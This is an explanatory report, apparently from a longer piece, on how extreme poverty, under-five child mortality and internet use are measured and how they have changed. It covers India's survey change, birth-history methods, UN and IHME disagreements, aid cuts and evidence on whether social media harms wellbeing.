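Whether the world met its target of halving extreme poverty between 1990 and 2015 depends on how China's prices are treated. The world met the target according to Moatsos's averaged figures, but if the official Chinese prices are taken at face value, it narrowly missed, with the rate falling from 21.2% to about 12%. The choice matters much less for the years since 2000, because by then China's food prices were mostly market prices. Moatsos estimates that China's poverty rate fell from 33% in 2000 to 19% in 2010 and 5% in 2018.

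### India's new survey

A change of survey in India could distort the recent world total more than one in any other country. India's 2022–23 consumption survey replaced a single recall period with several. Interviewers now ask about food and other frequent purchases over a short period, which people remember better. They ask about occasional purchases such as clothing over a longer period, so a family that bought no shoes last month can still have earlier purchases counted. Both changes tend to raise recorded consumption, especially near the poverty line.

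Analysts can measure this effect because interviewers in 2011–12 tried both recall methods on separate samples of households. At the $2.15 line, the poverty rate that year was 22.9% by the older method and 16.2% by the newer one. The World Bank's estimate for 2022–23, at the same line, was 2.3%. Measured from the older method's rate, poverty fell by 20.6 percentage points, but 6.7 of those, about a third, come from the change in how interviewers asked the questions. The other 13.9 points are the fall measured with the same type of recall.

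Even that may be too much, because the 2022–23 survey also had a different questionnaire, more visits to each household and a new sample design, as Our World in Data notes. No earlier survey tested those changes alongside the old design, so nobody can remove their effect in the same way. The World Bank has adjusted its earlier Indian figures to make them more comparable, but economists still disagree about how well the adjustment works.

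Moatsos's estimates offer a partial check because he finished them before the new survey existed. They show India's basic needs poverty rate falling from 32% in 2000 to 23% in 2010 and 9% in 2018. The later part of that decline is projected from economic growth rather than based on interviews, so it is less certain, but it can't be the result of the new questionnaire.

India recorded 75 million people living below $3.00 a day in 2022–23. If the true number were twice that, the world poverty rate would be about one percentage point higher. That would erase several years of recent global progress, but only a small part of the 26-point fall since 2000.

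### Have people who are still poor gained anything?

In November 2026 the World Bank warned that the extreme poor are being left behind. Between 1990 and 2026 the world's average consumption rose from $13 to $22 a day, while the average for the extreme poor rose only from $1.80 to $1.95 and has fallen over the past decade.

This average can mislead because it covers a different group of people each year. Suppose three people live on $1.00, $2.00 and $2.80 a day, an average of $1.93. If each becomes 10% better off, the third passes the $3.00 line and leaves the group. The other two now have $1.10 and $2.20, so the average among the poor falls by 15%, to $1.65, even though all three people are better off.

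It is fairer to compare the same share of the population in both years. In 1990 the extremely poor were the poorest 43% of humanity, and they averaged $1.80. In 2026 the poorest 43% include the 9.8% who are still below the line, averaging $1.95, and another 33% above it, who have at least $3.00. Even if everyone in the second group had exactly $3.00, the average for the poorest 43% would be $2.76, or 53% more than in 1990. Many of them have far more than that. If the second group averages $5.00, which is plausible given that half of humanity lives on more than about $9, the overall average is $4.30, and the poorest 43% have gained proportionally more than the world as a whole.

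The World Bank's own growth incidence curves make the same kind of comparison within regions, showing how fast consumption grew at each point of the distribution, from the poorest to the richest. Between 2000 and 2019, consumption grew at almost every point in all six regions. Growth in Sub-Saharan Africa was modest, but it was faster in percentage terms for poorer households than for richer ones. In East Asia, consumption grew by more than 6% a year across much of the distribution.

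But the Bank's warning is much more convincing for recent years. Between 2019 and 2025, growth among the poorest in Sub-Saharan Africa was close to zero, and in the Middle East group, which includes Afghanistan and Pakistan, the poorest people's consumption fell. These comparisons use fixed points in the distribution, so people leaving poverty can't explain the result. South Asia was the exception, with fairly strong growth among poorer households.

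Some of the poverty that remains is also very deep. The United Nations' *World Poverty Through a Broader Lens* counts nearly 300 million people living on less than $1.50 a day. Even if each of them consumed 50% more, the number of people below $3.00 would not change.

The World Bank's Prosperity Gap avoids the problem by having no cut-off. It is the average factor by which people's incomes would have to be multiplied to reach a fixed, fairly comfortable standard. Someone on $2 a day counts ten times as much as someone on $20, so gains among the poorest affect the measure most, and nobody drops out of the calculation by crossing a line. The gap halved between 1990 and 2013, according to the World Bank, and has since narrowed by barely 1% a year.

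### Which conclusions depend on the line?

The share of people in poverty has fallen since 2000 whether the line is set at $3.00, $4.20 or $8.30 a day, or at the cost of a basic diet. No plausible correction to India's survey reverses this. The evidence from basic needs lines is firm only until about 2008, but the researchers who developed those lines also find that poverty fell in the 2000s.

Whether the number of poor people has fallen depends on the poverty line. It has dropped by more than half at $3.00 a day, stayed roughly level at $8.30, and risen at $30. The claim that a billion people have escaped poverty since 2000 therefore refers to extreme poverty, and most of those people would still be considered poor in a middle-income country.

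The choice of line also changes which region has the most poor people. At $3.00, 73% of the world's poor lived in Sub-Saharan Africa in 2025 and 12% in South Asia. At $8.30, about 41% lived in South Asia and a third in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to the World Bank. About 1.5 billion South Asians fall below the $8.30 line, and fewer than one in ten of them count as extremely poor.

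## How are child deaths counted where few are registered, and how far have they fallen?

Child mortality is in one way simpler to measure than poverty, because nobody has to choose a poverty line. But most young children who die live in countries where families rarely register a death, so statisticians can't rely on counting death certificates. *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (Sharrow, Hug and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind the UN's March release, shows that low-income countries have 31% of the world's under-five deaths but 14% of the data points, while high-income countries have 1% of the deaths and 22% of the data points. About 84% of low-income countries rely entirely on household surveys and censuses, in which interviewers ask women about their children.

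### From a mother's answers to a death rate

The better kind of interview produces a full birth history. The interviewer asks a woman when each of her children was born, whether the child is still alive and, if not, at what age the child died.

Suppose a mother interviewed in December 2024 lists three children. A daughter born in March 2015 is alive, a son born in June 2019 died at eight months, and a second daughter, born in January 2022, is alive. To estimate mortality for 2020–24, analysts sort her answers by date and age. The son's death in February 2020 counts as a death between the ages of one month and one year, but his birth falls outside the period. The elder daughter adds only the first weeks of survival in 2020, before she turned five. The younger daughter adds a birth and nearly three years of survival, but nobody knows yet whether she will reach five.

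Many children in any survey are like the younger daughter, so dividing deaths by births would understate mortality. Analysts instead calculate the risk of dying in each age band and combine the risks. These invented figures pool the answers of many mothers.

| Age band | Children at risk, 2020–24 | Deaths | Risk of dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 2,000 | 50 | 2.5% |
| 1–11 months | 1,900 | 38 | 2.0% |
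| 1–4 years | 1,500 | 24 | 1.6% |

A child who faced all three risks would have a probability of 0.975 × 0.980 × 0.984, or 0.940, of reaching age five. The under-five mortality rate is therefore 1,000 × (1 − 0.940), or 60 deaths per 1,000 live births. Dividing the 112 deaths by the 2,000 births would have given 56. Real calculations use narrower age bands to account more accurately for children observed for only part of a band.

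Even if every mother remembers perfectly, 112 deaths is few enough for chance to affect the estimated rate. Sharrow and colleagues approximate this error in registration data from small populations by dividing the rate by the number of births and taking the square root. Here that is √(0.06 ÷ 2,000), or about 5.5 per 1,000, so the true rate could easily lie between 51 and 69 per 1,000. Analysts therefore often pool several years of a survey, which makes sudden changes hard to see.

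A summary birth history is much quicker to collect because the interviewer asks only how many children a woman has had and how many have died. Her answers don't show when the children died, so analysts estimate the timing with a model, traditionally from the woman's age. Since 2014 the UN group has preferred to use the time since her first birth, partly because survival among the children of very young mothers may not be representative. The group leaves out summary histories when the same survey also has full ones.

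### What interviews miss

Surveys can interview only living mothers, so they can miss the deaths of children whose mothers have also died. This matters most where HIV is common, because an untreated mother may pass the virus to her baby and both may die. The UN group adjusts its survey data for this.

Dates can be wrong too. Surveys often ask many health questions about children born after a certain date, and an interviewer can avoid them by recording a birth as slightly earlier. If the child died, this can move the death into an earlier period, making recent mortality look lower and the decline steeper. Mothers also tend to round an age at death to twelve months, which moves some deaths from the first year of life to the second without changing the under-five rate. Some mothers never mention a baby who lived for only a few hours.

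Other gaps come from missing surveys. The latest high-quality data point is on average 6.5 years old in sub-Saharan Africa and 8.7 years old in fragile and conflict-affected countries. Only 41 of the 200 countries and territories have high-quality data for 2024, and most of those are rich. The 2024 rate for Africa is therefore largely extrapolated.

War makes child deaths even harder to count, because families flee and a trend averaged over several years hides a sudden rise in deaths. The UN group therefore adds deaths from crises separately. In Burkina Faso, for example, conflict and other crises had closed 426 health facilities by January 2024. Sharrow and colleagues estimate that the country's under-five mortality rate nonetheless fell from 100.8 in 2015 to 74.9 in 2024. Their range for 2024 is 46.8 to 119.1, so the rate may well have fallen, but a rise can't be ruled out.

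### Reconciling surveys that disagree

Most countries have several surveys, and they often give different rates for the same year. As Alkema, New and colleagues explain in *Child Mortality Estimation 2013*, the UN group switched that year to a method called the Bayesian B-spline bias-reduction model. A spline is a smooth curve built from overlapping bumps. Alkema (2020), in *Estimating time trends for WPP21*, writes it in this form:

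rate(t) = b₁(t) × a₁ + b₂(t) × a₂ + … + b_K(t) × a_K

Each b is a bump with a fixed shape that covers a few years, and each a sets the height of one bump. The statisticians choose heights that keep the curve close to the survey results, with a penalty for abrupt changes in pace. Estimated mortality therefore keeps falling about as fast as before unless the data clearly show otherwise.

Some surveys consistently overestimate or underestimate child mortality. Alkema and New (2014), in *Global estimation of child mortality using a Bayesian B-spline Bias-reduction model*, estimate these biases along with the mortality curve. Suppose one survey puts a country's 2010 rate at 80 and another at 100, with standard errors of 5 and 10. If each is weighted by one over its squared standard error, the first gets four times the weight of the second, and the average is 84. Now suppose the second survey is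 of a type that tends to come out 10% too high. Correcting for this lowers its estimate to 91 and the average to 82. The model does this weighting and correction for all surveys and years at once.

After a country's last survey, the model has no new data to fit, so it extends the curve using the country's own earlier pace of change and the changes seen around the world. Estimates for a country with no survey since 2018 will therefore usually show continued progress, even if progress stopped in 2020.

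The group publishes 90% uncertainty intervals, which have a 90% chance of containing the true value, given the data and the model's assumptions. They don't account for mistakes in those assumptions. The estimated world rate fell from 76.7 deaths per 1,000 births in 2000 (interval 75.7 to 77.9) to 37.4 in 2024 (interval 36.0 to 40.2). The 2024 interval is almost twice as wide, although the rate is half as high, because there is less survey data so far for recent years. It also extends further above the estimate than below it, so if the estimate is far off, it is more likely to be too low than too high.

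### Why do the UN and its main rival disagree?

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, makes its own estimates for the Global Burden of Disease study. It estimates that 4.6 million children under five died in 2024, according to the Gates Foundation's *With Child Deaths Projected to Rise for the First Time This Century* (2025). The UN estimates 4.9 million, and IHME's figure is just below the UN's interval of 4.7 to 5.2 million.

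Both teams rely heavily on the same surveys, so most of the gap probably comes from how they analyze them. The UN group fits its curves to mortality data alone. IHME has also used predictors such as income and mothers' schooling, so it may estimate a lower rate than the UN for a country with old surveys but a growing economy. The teams also use different birth figures. Even if their death rates were identical, about 5% fewer births would produce IHME's lower total. The published totals don't show how much each difference contributes.

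In an early version of their paper, *Global estimation of child mortality* (2013), Alkema and New expected the intervals from IHME's 2012 model to contain the true value more or less often than they should, because the model made no allowance for biased data. But they were proposing a rival model, and IHME has since revised its own.

The gap of 0.3 million is small compared with the fall of more than five million since 2000. It is a serious problem only when judging whether deaths rose or fell from one year to the next.

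### How far have child deaths fallen?

The world's under-five mortality rate has halved since 2000, and so has the number of deaths. These are the UN group's March 2026 estimates.

| | 2000 | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-five deaths per 1,000 births | 76.7 | 42.9 | 37.4 |
| Under-five deaths | 10.1 million | 6.1 million | 4.9 million |
| Deaths in the first 28 days | 4.1 million | 2.8 million | 2.3 million |
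| Deaths at 1–59 months | 6.0 million | 3.3 million | 2.6 million |

The decline began long before 2000. In 1950, nearly one child in four died before the age of five. By 1990 it was one in 11, and by 2024 one in 27 (Parrou and Kraus, 2026, *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled*).

Most of the fall since 2000 came before 2015. To compare periods of different lengths, demographers use the annual rate of reduction:

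annual rate of reduction = ln(start rate ÷ end rate) ÷ years

The logarithm turns the total fall into a steady percentage decline per year. The decline was ln(76.7 ÷ 42.9) ÷ 15, or 3.9% a year, in 2000–15 and ln(42.9 ÷ 37.4) ÷ 9, or 1.5% a year, in 2015–24. That is a 61% slowdown, consistent with the UN's statement that progress has slowed by more than 60%.

The size of the slowdown is much less certain. The UN group's interval is 0.8% to 1.9% a year for the recent pace and 3.7% to 4.0% for the earlier pace. The extremes of these intervals imply that progress slowed by somewhere between half and four-fifths. NDTV's *A new study on child mortality details that 4.9 million children died* reports that five papers in the *British Medical Journal* give the same total and the same two rates. The papers probably aren't independent confirmation, since such a close match suggests that they present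 the same estimates. The researchers also warned that the data were sparse.

Part of the slowdown reflects where children are born. The regional figures have a peculiar feature.

| Region | Rate in 2000 | Rate in 2015 | Rate in 2024 | Annual reduction 2000–15 | Annual reduction 2015–24 | Deaths in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 152.4 | 85.8 | 71.6 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 2,830,000 |
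| Central and Southern Asia | 91.2 | 47.0 | 32.0 | 4.4% | 4.3% | 1,242,000 |
| Northern Africa and Western Asia | 50.9 | 29.3 | 26.1 | 3.7% | 1.3% | 306,000 |
| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia | 39.7 | 16.5 | 13.0 | 5.9% | 2.6% | 270,000 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 32.7 | 18.3 | 15.4 | 3.9% | 1.9% | 143,000 |
| Europe and Northern America | 9.7 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 54,000 |
| Oceania | 31.1 | 25.5 | 18.9 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 13,000 |
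| World | 76.7 | 42.9 | 37.4 | 3.9% | 1.5% | 4,858,000 |

Since 2015, the world's child mortality rate has fallen more slowly than the rate in every region but one. This is possible because a growing share of births is in sub-Saharan Africa, the region with the highest mortality. Its share of the world's births rose from about 25% in 2015 to 30% in 2024, while births in Eastern Asia fell by almost half. These are rough estimates, made by dividing each region's child deaths by its mortality rate.

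If each region had kept its 2015 share of births, the regional rates for 2024 would give a world rate of about 34, and the recent pace of decline would be about 2.7% a year. The same correction raises the earlier pace to about 4.3%. By this rough estimate, the pace still fell by a bit more than a third, and the shift in where children are born accounts for about a third of the reported slowdown.

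The official figure is still correct for the average risk to a newborn worldwide, but the corrected one is better for judging whether the places where children are born are getting safer. The decline in the number of deaths has also slowed less, from 3.3% a year before 2015 to 2.5% a year since, because fewer babies are born each year.

The decline in child mortality has slowed a great deal in sub-Saharan Africa but barely in Central and Southern Asia, even though sub-Saharan Africa started with much higher mortality and has the most room for improvement. Still, only Niger, Nigeria and Somalia had rates above 100 deaths per 1,000 live births in 2024, compared with 41 countries in 2000.

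### What do young children die of?

The cause of a child's death is harder to establish than the death itself, because children who die at home often have no medical certificate. Researchers have to rely partly on relatives' descriptions of the illness. The UN group first fully combined its death totals with estimates of causes in its March 2026 release.

Newborns now make up 47% of under-five deaths, up from 41% in 2000. Complications of premature birth cause 36% of newborn deaths, and complications during labour and delivery another 21%. Among children aged 1–59 months, the leading causes are malaria (17%), pneumonia (16%) and diarrhoea (12%).

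Death rates from infections have fallen faster than those from prematurity. Between 2000 and 2024, the death rate at 1–59 months fell by 75% for diarrhoea and 63% for pneumonia, while the newborn death rate from prematurity fell by 30%. Health workers can prevent or treat many infections with cheap measures such as vaccines and rehydration, whereas a baby born two months early may need warmth, oxygen and trained staff around the clock.

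In sub-Saharan Africa, about 1.1 million newborns died in 2024, almost the same number as in 2000. The newborn death rate fell by about a third, but births rose enough to keep the number of deaths nearly unchanged. Malaria deaths among children aged 1–59 months in the region rose by 6% between 2015 and 2024, but births rose by 12%, so the death rate fell slightly.

Deaths from malnutrition are especially difficult to count. The UN group attributes more than 100,000 deaths in 2024 directly to severe acute malnutrition. UNICEF notes that this figure excludes newborns and that death records often omit malnutrition as an underlying cause. An older estimate, cited by Sharrow and colleagues, links 45% of under-five deaths to undernutrition, because undernourished children are more likely to die of infections. Unlike the UN group's figure, this estimate includes children whose recorded cause of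 death would be pneumonia or diarrhoea.

Child mortality still varies widely between countries. Parrou and Kraus calculate that a boy born in Chad is 39 times more likely to die before his fifth birthday than one born in Norway. Within countries, children in the poorest households are about twice as likely to die as those in the richest.

### Did child deaths rise in 2025?

Nobody has counted the world's child deaths for 2025 or 2026. Parrou and Kraus, writing in October 2026, still give 2024 as the latest year. All global totals for later years are projections, and they differ even on whether deaths are rising or falling.

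In modelling for the Gates Foundation, a charity that funds global health programmes, IHME projects that under-five deaths will rise by just over 200,000 in 2025, from 4.6 to 4.8 million, which would be the first increase this century. The main reason is a sharp fall in health aid. Sharrow and colleagues cite projections by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, that aid for health and population services would fall by 14–29% in 2025.

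The UN group's main scenario extends recent mortality trends and projects 27.3 million child deaths between 2025 and 2030, an average of about 4.6 million a year, compared with 4.9 million in 2024. If death rates stayed at their 2024 levels, the total would be 29.7 million, and population growth would raise annual deaths to 5.0 million by 2030. Neither scenario models aid cuts. IHME projects a rise to 4.8 million deaths in 2025, but comparing that figure with the UN's for 2024 would wrongly suggest a fall.

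Sharrow and colleagues summarise several studies of how aid cuts could affect child deaths. The Gates Foundation's *2025 Goalkeepers Report* estimates that a lasting 20% cut in health aid would cause 1.2 million additional under-five deaths by 2030. Cavalcanti and colleagues estimate 4.5 million across 133 countries. Stover and colleagues estimate 2.5 million in 25 countries if specific health programmes lose all their funding. Much of the difference arises because the teams assume cuts of different sizes and include different countries. The results also depend on how much of the lost money governments and other donors replace, which nobody knew when the teams ran their models.

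Gibson and colleagues instead studied 67 countries affected by past aid sanctions and found that the average disruption raised infant and under-five mortality by 3–4% a year. This is better evidence that losing aid kills children, because it is based on deaths that followed real cuts. But donors often impose sanctions after coups or during conflicts, which can kill children in other ways, so the effect of losing aid alone may be smaller.

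*Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts* (Kenny and Sandefur, 2025) estimates 500,000 to 1,000,000 lives lost from the recent American aid cuts, based on the fall in money spent, or 670,000 to 1,600,000, based on the fall in money committed. These figures cover people of all ages and come from financial data rather than death records. In *We Don't Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts*, Kenny argues that the effect in humanitarian crises is unknown because nobody collects representative data there.

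Some evidence points against a rise in child deaths. Gavi's *The state of global immunisation in eight charts*, from July 2026, reports improving vaccination coverage, particularly in lower-income countries. Gavi's *Measles is making a comeback in some countries*, from November, puts global measles deaths at a historic low. Gavi is an alliance that funds vaccines, so it has an interest in presenting vaccination as a success. Measles also caused under 2% of under-five deaths in 2024, and deaths from malaria or birth complications could still have risen.

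A rise in child deaths in 2025 is plausible, because the cuts were large and mortality was already falling slowly. But an increase of 200,000 deaths would be hard to detect in the world total without good new data, because it is less than half the width of the UN's uncertainty interval for 2024.

The cuts have also reduced the chance of getting such data. At the start of 2025 the Demographic and Health Surveys, which have supplied more than half of all data points on child mortality since 1950, lost much of their funding. Birth histories cover past years, so a mother interviewed in 2029 can still report a child who died in 2025, but only if there is funding for the interview.

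## How many people use the internet, and are they better off for it?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) puts the number of internet users at 6.3 billion for 2026. It has to estimate much of that total because many governments rarely ask people whether they have been online lately, even though this is easier to ask than what their household ate last month or when a child died. Economists and psychologists have studied separately whether being online does people any good, and the answer seems to depend on who goes online and what they do there.

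### How ITU counts users

According to Our World in Data, an internet user is anyone who has gone online in the past three months, from any place and on any device, including a games console or a digital television. Someone who went online once in that time, on a borrowed phone, counts the same as someone who works online all day.

The best data come from household surveys. Relatively few countries run them, mainly because of the cost, and results can take two years or more to appear, according to ITU's methodology note (2025). Surveys also differ in the ages they cover and the period they ask about, so UNICEF's *Proportion of individuals using the Internet* warns that the data are not always strictly comparable.

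Where a country has no survey, ITU's statisticians predict internet use from things they do know, such as mobile broadband subscriptions, prices and income per person. Slides from ITU describe regressions on a transformed share, which in general form look like this:

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the share of people online and the x's are the predictors. The statisticians estimate a and the b's from countries that have surveys. The transformation keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%. If more subscriptions raise the right-hand side from −1.0 to −0.8, the predicted share rises from 27% to 31%. To check a model, they hold back a tenth of the data, predict it from the rest, and repeat this for each tenth.

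In the 2022 round, 4 of the 18 models for overall internet use and 7 of the 14 for young people's use violated the method's statistical assumptions, so the breakdowns by age are probably less reliable than the overall figure.

ITU estimates current-year internet use from each country's past growth and the growth of countries with similar levels of use. As with the estimates of child deaths, a sudden stall would not show up until a survey recorded it.

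Surveys also rarely include children under five, of whom there are roughly 650 million. If ITU applies survey results to the whole population, the 6.3 billion users could include several hundred million infants and toddlers. ITU advises caution about the total for this reason.

### How fast has use grown, and who is offline?

These figures come from data released at different times, and the numbers of people before 2024 are calculated from the shares. The value for about 2005 is from the World Bank, and the one for 2019 is from the Internet Society's *Moving the Needle on Universal and Meaningful Access*, which uses ITU data.

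| Year | Share of people online | People online |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 6.5% | 0.4 billion |
| About 2005 | 16% | 1.0 billion |
| 2019 | 54% | 4.2 billion |
| 2024 | 71% | 5.8 billion |
| 2025 | 74% | 6.1 billion |
| 2026 | 76% | 6.3 billion |

The number of internet users grew by 3.3% in 2025, slightly more than the 2.9% the year before, according to ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025). Growth has slowed over the longer run, from an average of roughly 6–7% a year between 2019 and 2024, based on the figures in the table.

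Revisions to estimates of internet users can be larger than a year's growth. ITU first estimated that there were 5.5 billion users in 2024 and later raised that to 5.8 billion. Its first estimate for 2025 was 6.0 billion. The increase from 2024 is about 200 million using the revised figure, but half a billion using the original one.

About 2 billion people are still offline. The gaps are widest between rich and poor countries, according to ITU.

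| Comparison, 2026 | Higher share | Lower share |
|---|---|---|
| Countries by income | High-income: 93% | Low-income: 32% |
| Town and country | Urban: 82% | Rural: 63% |
| Age | 15–24: 86% | Everyone else: 74% |
| Sex | Men: 79% | Women: 74% |

The global gap in internet use between men and women looks small partly because it has closed in Europe and the Americas. In Africa, 40% of men and 31% of women were online in 2025, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population*. Women there were 78% as likely as men to be online, up from 70% in 2019.

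### Did internet use in poor countries jump in a year?

ITU's estimate of the share of people online in low-income countries rose from 23% in its 2025 edition to 32% in its 2026 edition. A nine-point gain in one year would be extraordinary, and most of the difference is probably not growth in internet use.

The number of internet users in the least developed countries, a UN group that overlaps heavily with the low-income group, grew by 7.4% in 2025. At that rate, 23% would rise to about 25%, so growth probably accounts for around two of the nine percentage points.

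The list of countries changed slightly too. ITU uses the World Bank's income groups, and in July 2026 only Togo left the low-income group, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). It moved up mainly because a census had lowered its estimated population by 11.7%, which raised its income per person. No country moved down. Togo has about nine million people, too few to affect the average noticeably.

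Ethiopia could matter more, because it has over 130 million people, about a sixth of the group, but it probably doesn't explain most of the rise in the average from 23% to 32%. Capital Ethiopia (2025) reported that the World Bank had left the country unclassified in July 2025, and a copy of the July 2026 list, *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026), shows it as low-income. ITU may therefore have left Ethiopia out of last year's average and included it this year. For that alone to cause the rise, about three-quarters of Ethiopians would have to be online. That seems unlikely, because Ethiopia scores only 26.5 out of 100 on the set of indicators that includes internet use in ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2026). If 30% of Ethiopians were online, adding the country would raise the average by about one point. The same publication also lists Ethiopia as low-income under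 the 2025 classification, so ITU may never have left it out.

The remaining gap of about six points most likely comes from revised estimates. A revision of that size would add roughly 45 million users, well within the increase from 6.0 to 6.1 billion that ITU made to its world estimate for 2025. New surveys or changes in the models could have caused the revision, but their effects are hard to separate in a group where so much of the data is estimated.

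Older data are also evidence against a sudden boom, because they show no sign of rapid growth before 2025. *Measuring digital development* put the average share of people online across low-income countries at 22.2% in its 2023 edition and 21.8% in its 2026 edition, which mainly uses data for 2024. These averages could hide some growth, because they give small countries as much weight as large ones and ITU doesn't revise the earlier edition.

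### Coverage, speed and price

About 97% of the world's people live within range of at least a 3G network, which is fast enough for basic internet use. Since 76% are online, roughly 1.7 billion people could get a signal but don't use the internet. Only about 250 million have no such signal.

Building more masts therefore won't be enough. In the low-income countries that *Measuring digital development* covers, average 4G coverage rose from 43% to 62% between the 2023 and 2026 editions, while average internet use stayed flat. Only about half of people in those countries own a mobile phone. People may also lack electricity, reading skills or anything useful to read in their own language.

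People who get online in poor countries have much more limited service. 5G reaches 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones. Mobile broadband subscribers use an average of 20 gigabytes a month in high-income countries and 3.4 in low-income ones, enough for many messages but only a few hours of video.

Price probably explains part of that difference. ITU tracks the cheapest mobile plan with at least five gigabytes a month. Its median price is 1.2% of average national income per person worldwide, but 6.1% in the least developed countries, compared with a common target of 2%. A person in those countries who earns half the average would have to spend about 12% of their income.

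It is harder to find out what people do online. According to a statistics update from ITU (2026), only 28% of countries report how many people use internet banking, and only eight have supplied data on overall digital skills since 2020. ITU's figures therefore show who is connected much better than they show what people get from it.

### Does internet access raise incomes?

People with internet access earn more than people without it, but this may be partly because richer people can more easily afford to connect. To test whether access itself raises incomes, economists have studied places that gained it for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects.

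The best-known study in Africa is *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), by Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen. In the late 2000s and early 2010s, undersea cables from Europe reached one African coastal country after another, but only places near the existing land network got faster internet straight away. Hjort and Poulsen compared changes in employment near that network with changes further away, before and after each cable arrived. This design, called difference-in-differences, cancels out fixed differences between places and any trend they share. Employment rose by 3% to 13%, depending on the dataset, and less educated workers gained as well. Hjort and Poulsen found little sign that jobs had simply moved from unconnected places.

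The economist David Roodman reanalysed the data in a 2024 comment and found that these results were mostly not robust. Hjort and Poulsen counted a place as connected if it lay within about 500 metres of the network, but most of the surveys didn't record locations that precisely. When Roodman located the survey sites differently or changed the distance, much of the effect disappeared. This is a serious objection, because the study's design depends on knowing which places were connected. He also found that a change of satellites at the end of 2009 had distorted the night-time light data used as a sign of economic growth. The study is now weak evidence for a specific number of jobs, though fast internet may still have created some.

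Kalvin Bahia and colleagues avoided part of this problem in *The Welfare Effects of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2020). They combined mobile operators' coverage records with a survey that interviewed the same Nigerian households three times between 2010 and 2016. After a year of coverage, households consumed about 6% more than they would have without it, and the effect grew to about 8% after two years. Extreme poverty, measured by the poverty line then in use, fell by about 4 percentage points after one year and 7 after two or more. More people were working, especially women.

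A similar study in Tanzania by the same group also found that coverage raised consumption and reduced poverty. The gains in paid work went mostly to younger, better educated men, while skilled women tended to move from farming into small businesses.

The main doubt about both studies is that operators put up masts where they expect customers to have money. Comparing each household with its own past removes permanent differences between areas, but not the possibility that covered areas would have grown faster anyway. The Nigerian effect is also very large for a measure of coverage rather than use. If only a third of covered households went online and nobody else benefited, users' consumption would have had to rise by about 24%. Non-users may well have benefited too, for instance by finding work in a neighbour's expanding shop. Still, the true effect seems likely to be positive but smaller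 than the estimate.

### Are people with internet access happier?

*A multiverse analysis of the associations between internet use and well-being* (2024), by Matti Vuorre and Andrew Przybylski, used Gallup interviews with 2.4 million people in 168 countries between 2006 and 2021. Researchers can analyse such data in many reasonable ways and may favour one that gives a striking result, so Vuorre and Przybylski ran 33,792 models with different measures, groups and control variables. In about 85% of them, people with internet access or recent use reported significantly higher wellbeing.

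That is strong evidence that the association doesn't depend on one analyst's choices, but much weaker evidence that the internet improves wellbeing. All the models use the same interviews, so thousands of them can share the same flaw. If people with more friends or better prospects are more likely to get online, and the survey doesn't fully measure friendships and prospects, every model's estimate of the internet's effect will include some of the effect of those advantages. The study also found an exception among women aged 15 to 24, for whom internet use was often associated with lower satisfaction with the place where they lived.

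Studies of social media in rich countries are better at separating cause from effect, and their results are less positive. Facebook launched in 2004 and opened to American colleges a few at a time. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students' answers to a national health survey before and after Facebook reached their college, using colleges that did not yet have it as the comparison group. Mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a typical difference between two students. They estimated that this was about a fifth of the harm from losing a job. The evidence suggested that students' mental health worsened because they compared themselves unfavourably with others.

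Whole colleges got access to Facebook at once, so the estimate has the advantage of including harm to students who never joined but whose classmates' social life moved online. But Facebook in 2004 had no endless feed of videos, and few students could use it on a phone, so the result may not apply to today's apps.

### What happens when people leave social media?

Experiments can measure the effects of recent apps by paying randomly chosen users to stop using them. Hunt Allcott and colleagues did this with Facebook before the 2018 American elections, in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). People who deactivated their accounts for four weeks freed up about an hour a day. Their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, but they knew less about the news.

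*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) reports two much larger experiments from 2020, with about 35,000 users in total. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. The Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, although the researchers had not planned to compare these groups. The comparison group also left, but only for the first week, and the experiments ran just before an unusually bitter election, when a break may have been especially welcome.

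Noah Castelo and colleagues (2025) found larger benefits when they asked 467 people to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks, while still allowing calls, texts and computer use. Mental health and attention improved. But only about a quarter of participants kept the block on for most of the period, and everyone had volunteered, presumably because many already wanted to use their phones less. As in every experiment of this kind, participants also knew what they had been asked to do, which can influence how people rate their own mood.

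### Has social media harmed teenagers?

The debate is most heated over adolescents. In a government survey, the share of American girls aged 12 to 17 who had experienced major depression in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to 25% in 2020. The psychologists Jean Twenge, in *iGen* (2017), and Jonathan Haidt, in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), blame the spread of smartphones and social media. They point to the timing, to similar trends in several other rich countries, and to the larger rise among girls, who use social media more. Haidt also argues that experiments on individuals can miss the benefit of everyone quitting social media together, because a girl who quits alone loses touch with her friends.

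Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature*, replied that researchers have looked for large effects for years and mostly found small or mixed ones. Distressed teenagers may also turn to social media more, which would produce the same association. Amy Orben and Przybylski reported in 2019 that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing, a correlation of about 0.06. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues objected that this figure combined social media with television and boys with girls. For girls' social media use alone, they found correlations up to about three times as large.

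A small average effect can still matter. Suppose distress follows a bell curve and the worst-off 12% count as depressed. If everyone's mental health worsens by 0.085 standard deviations, the effect Braghieri and his co-authors found, the share rises to about 14%. In a large country, that means hundreds of thousands more depressed teenagers. But a rise from 12% to 25% would take a shift of 0.5 standard deviations, about six times as much. On these numbers, social media could have contributed to the rise without being its main cause, unless today's apps are far more harmful than early Facebook was.

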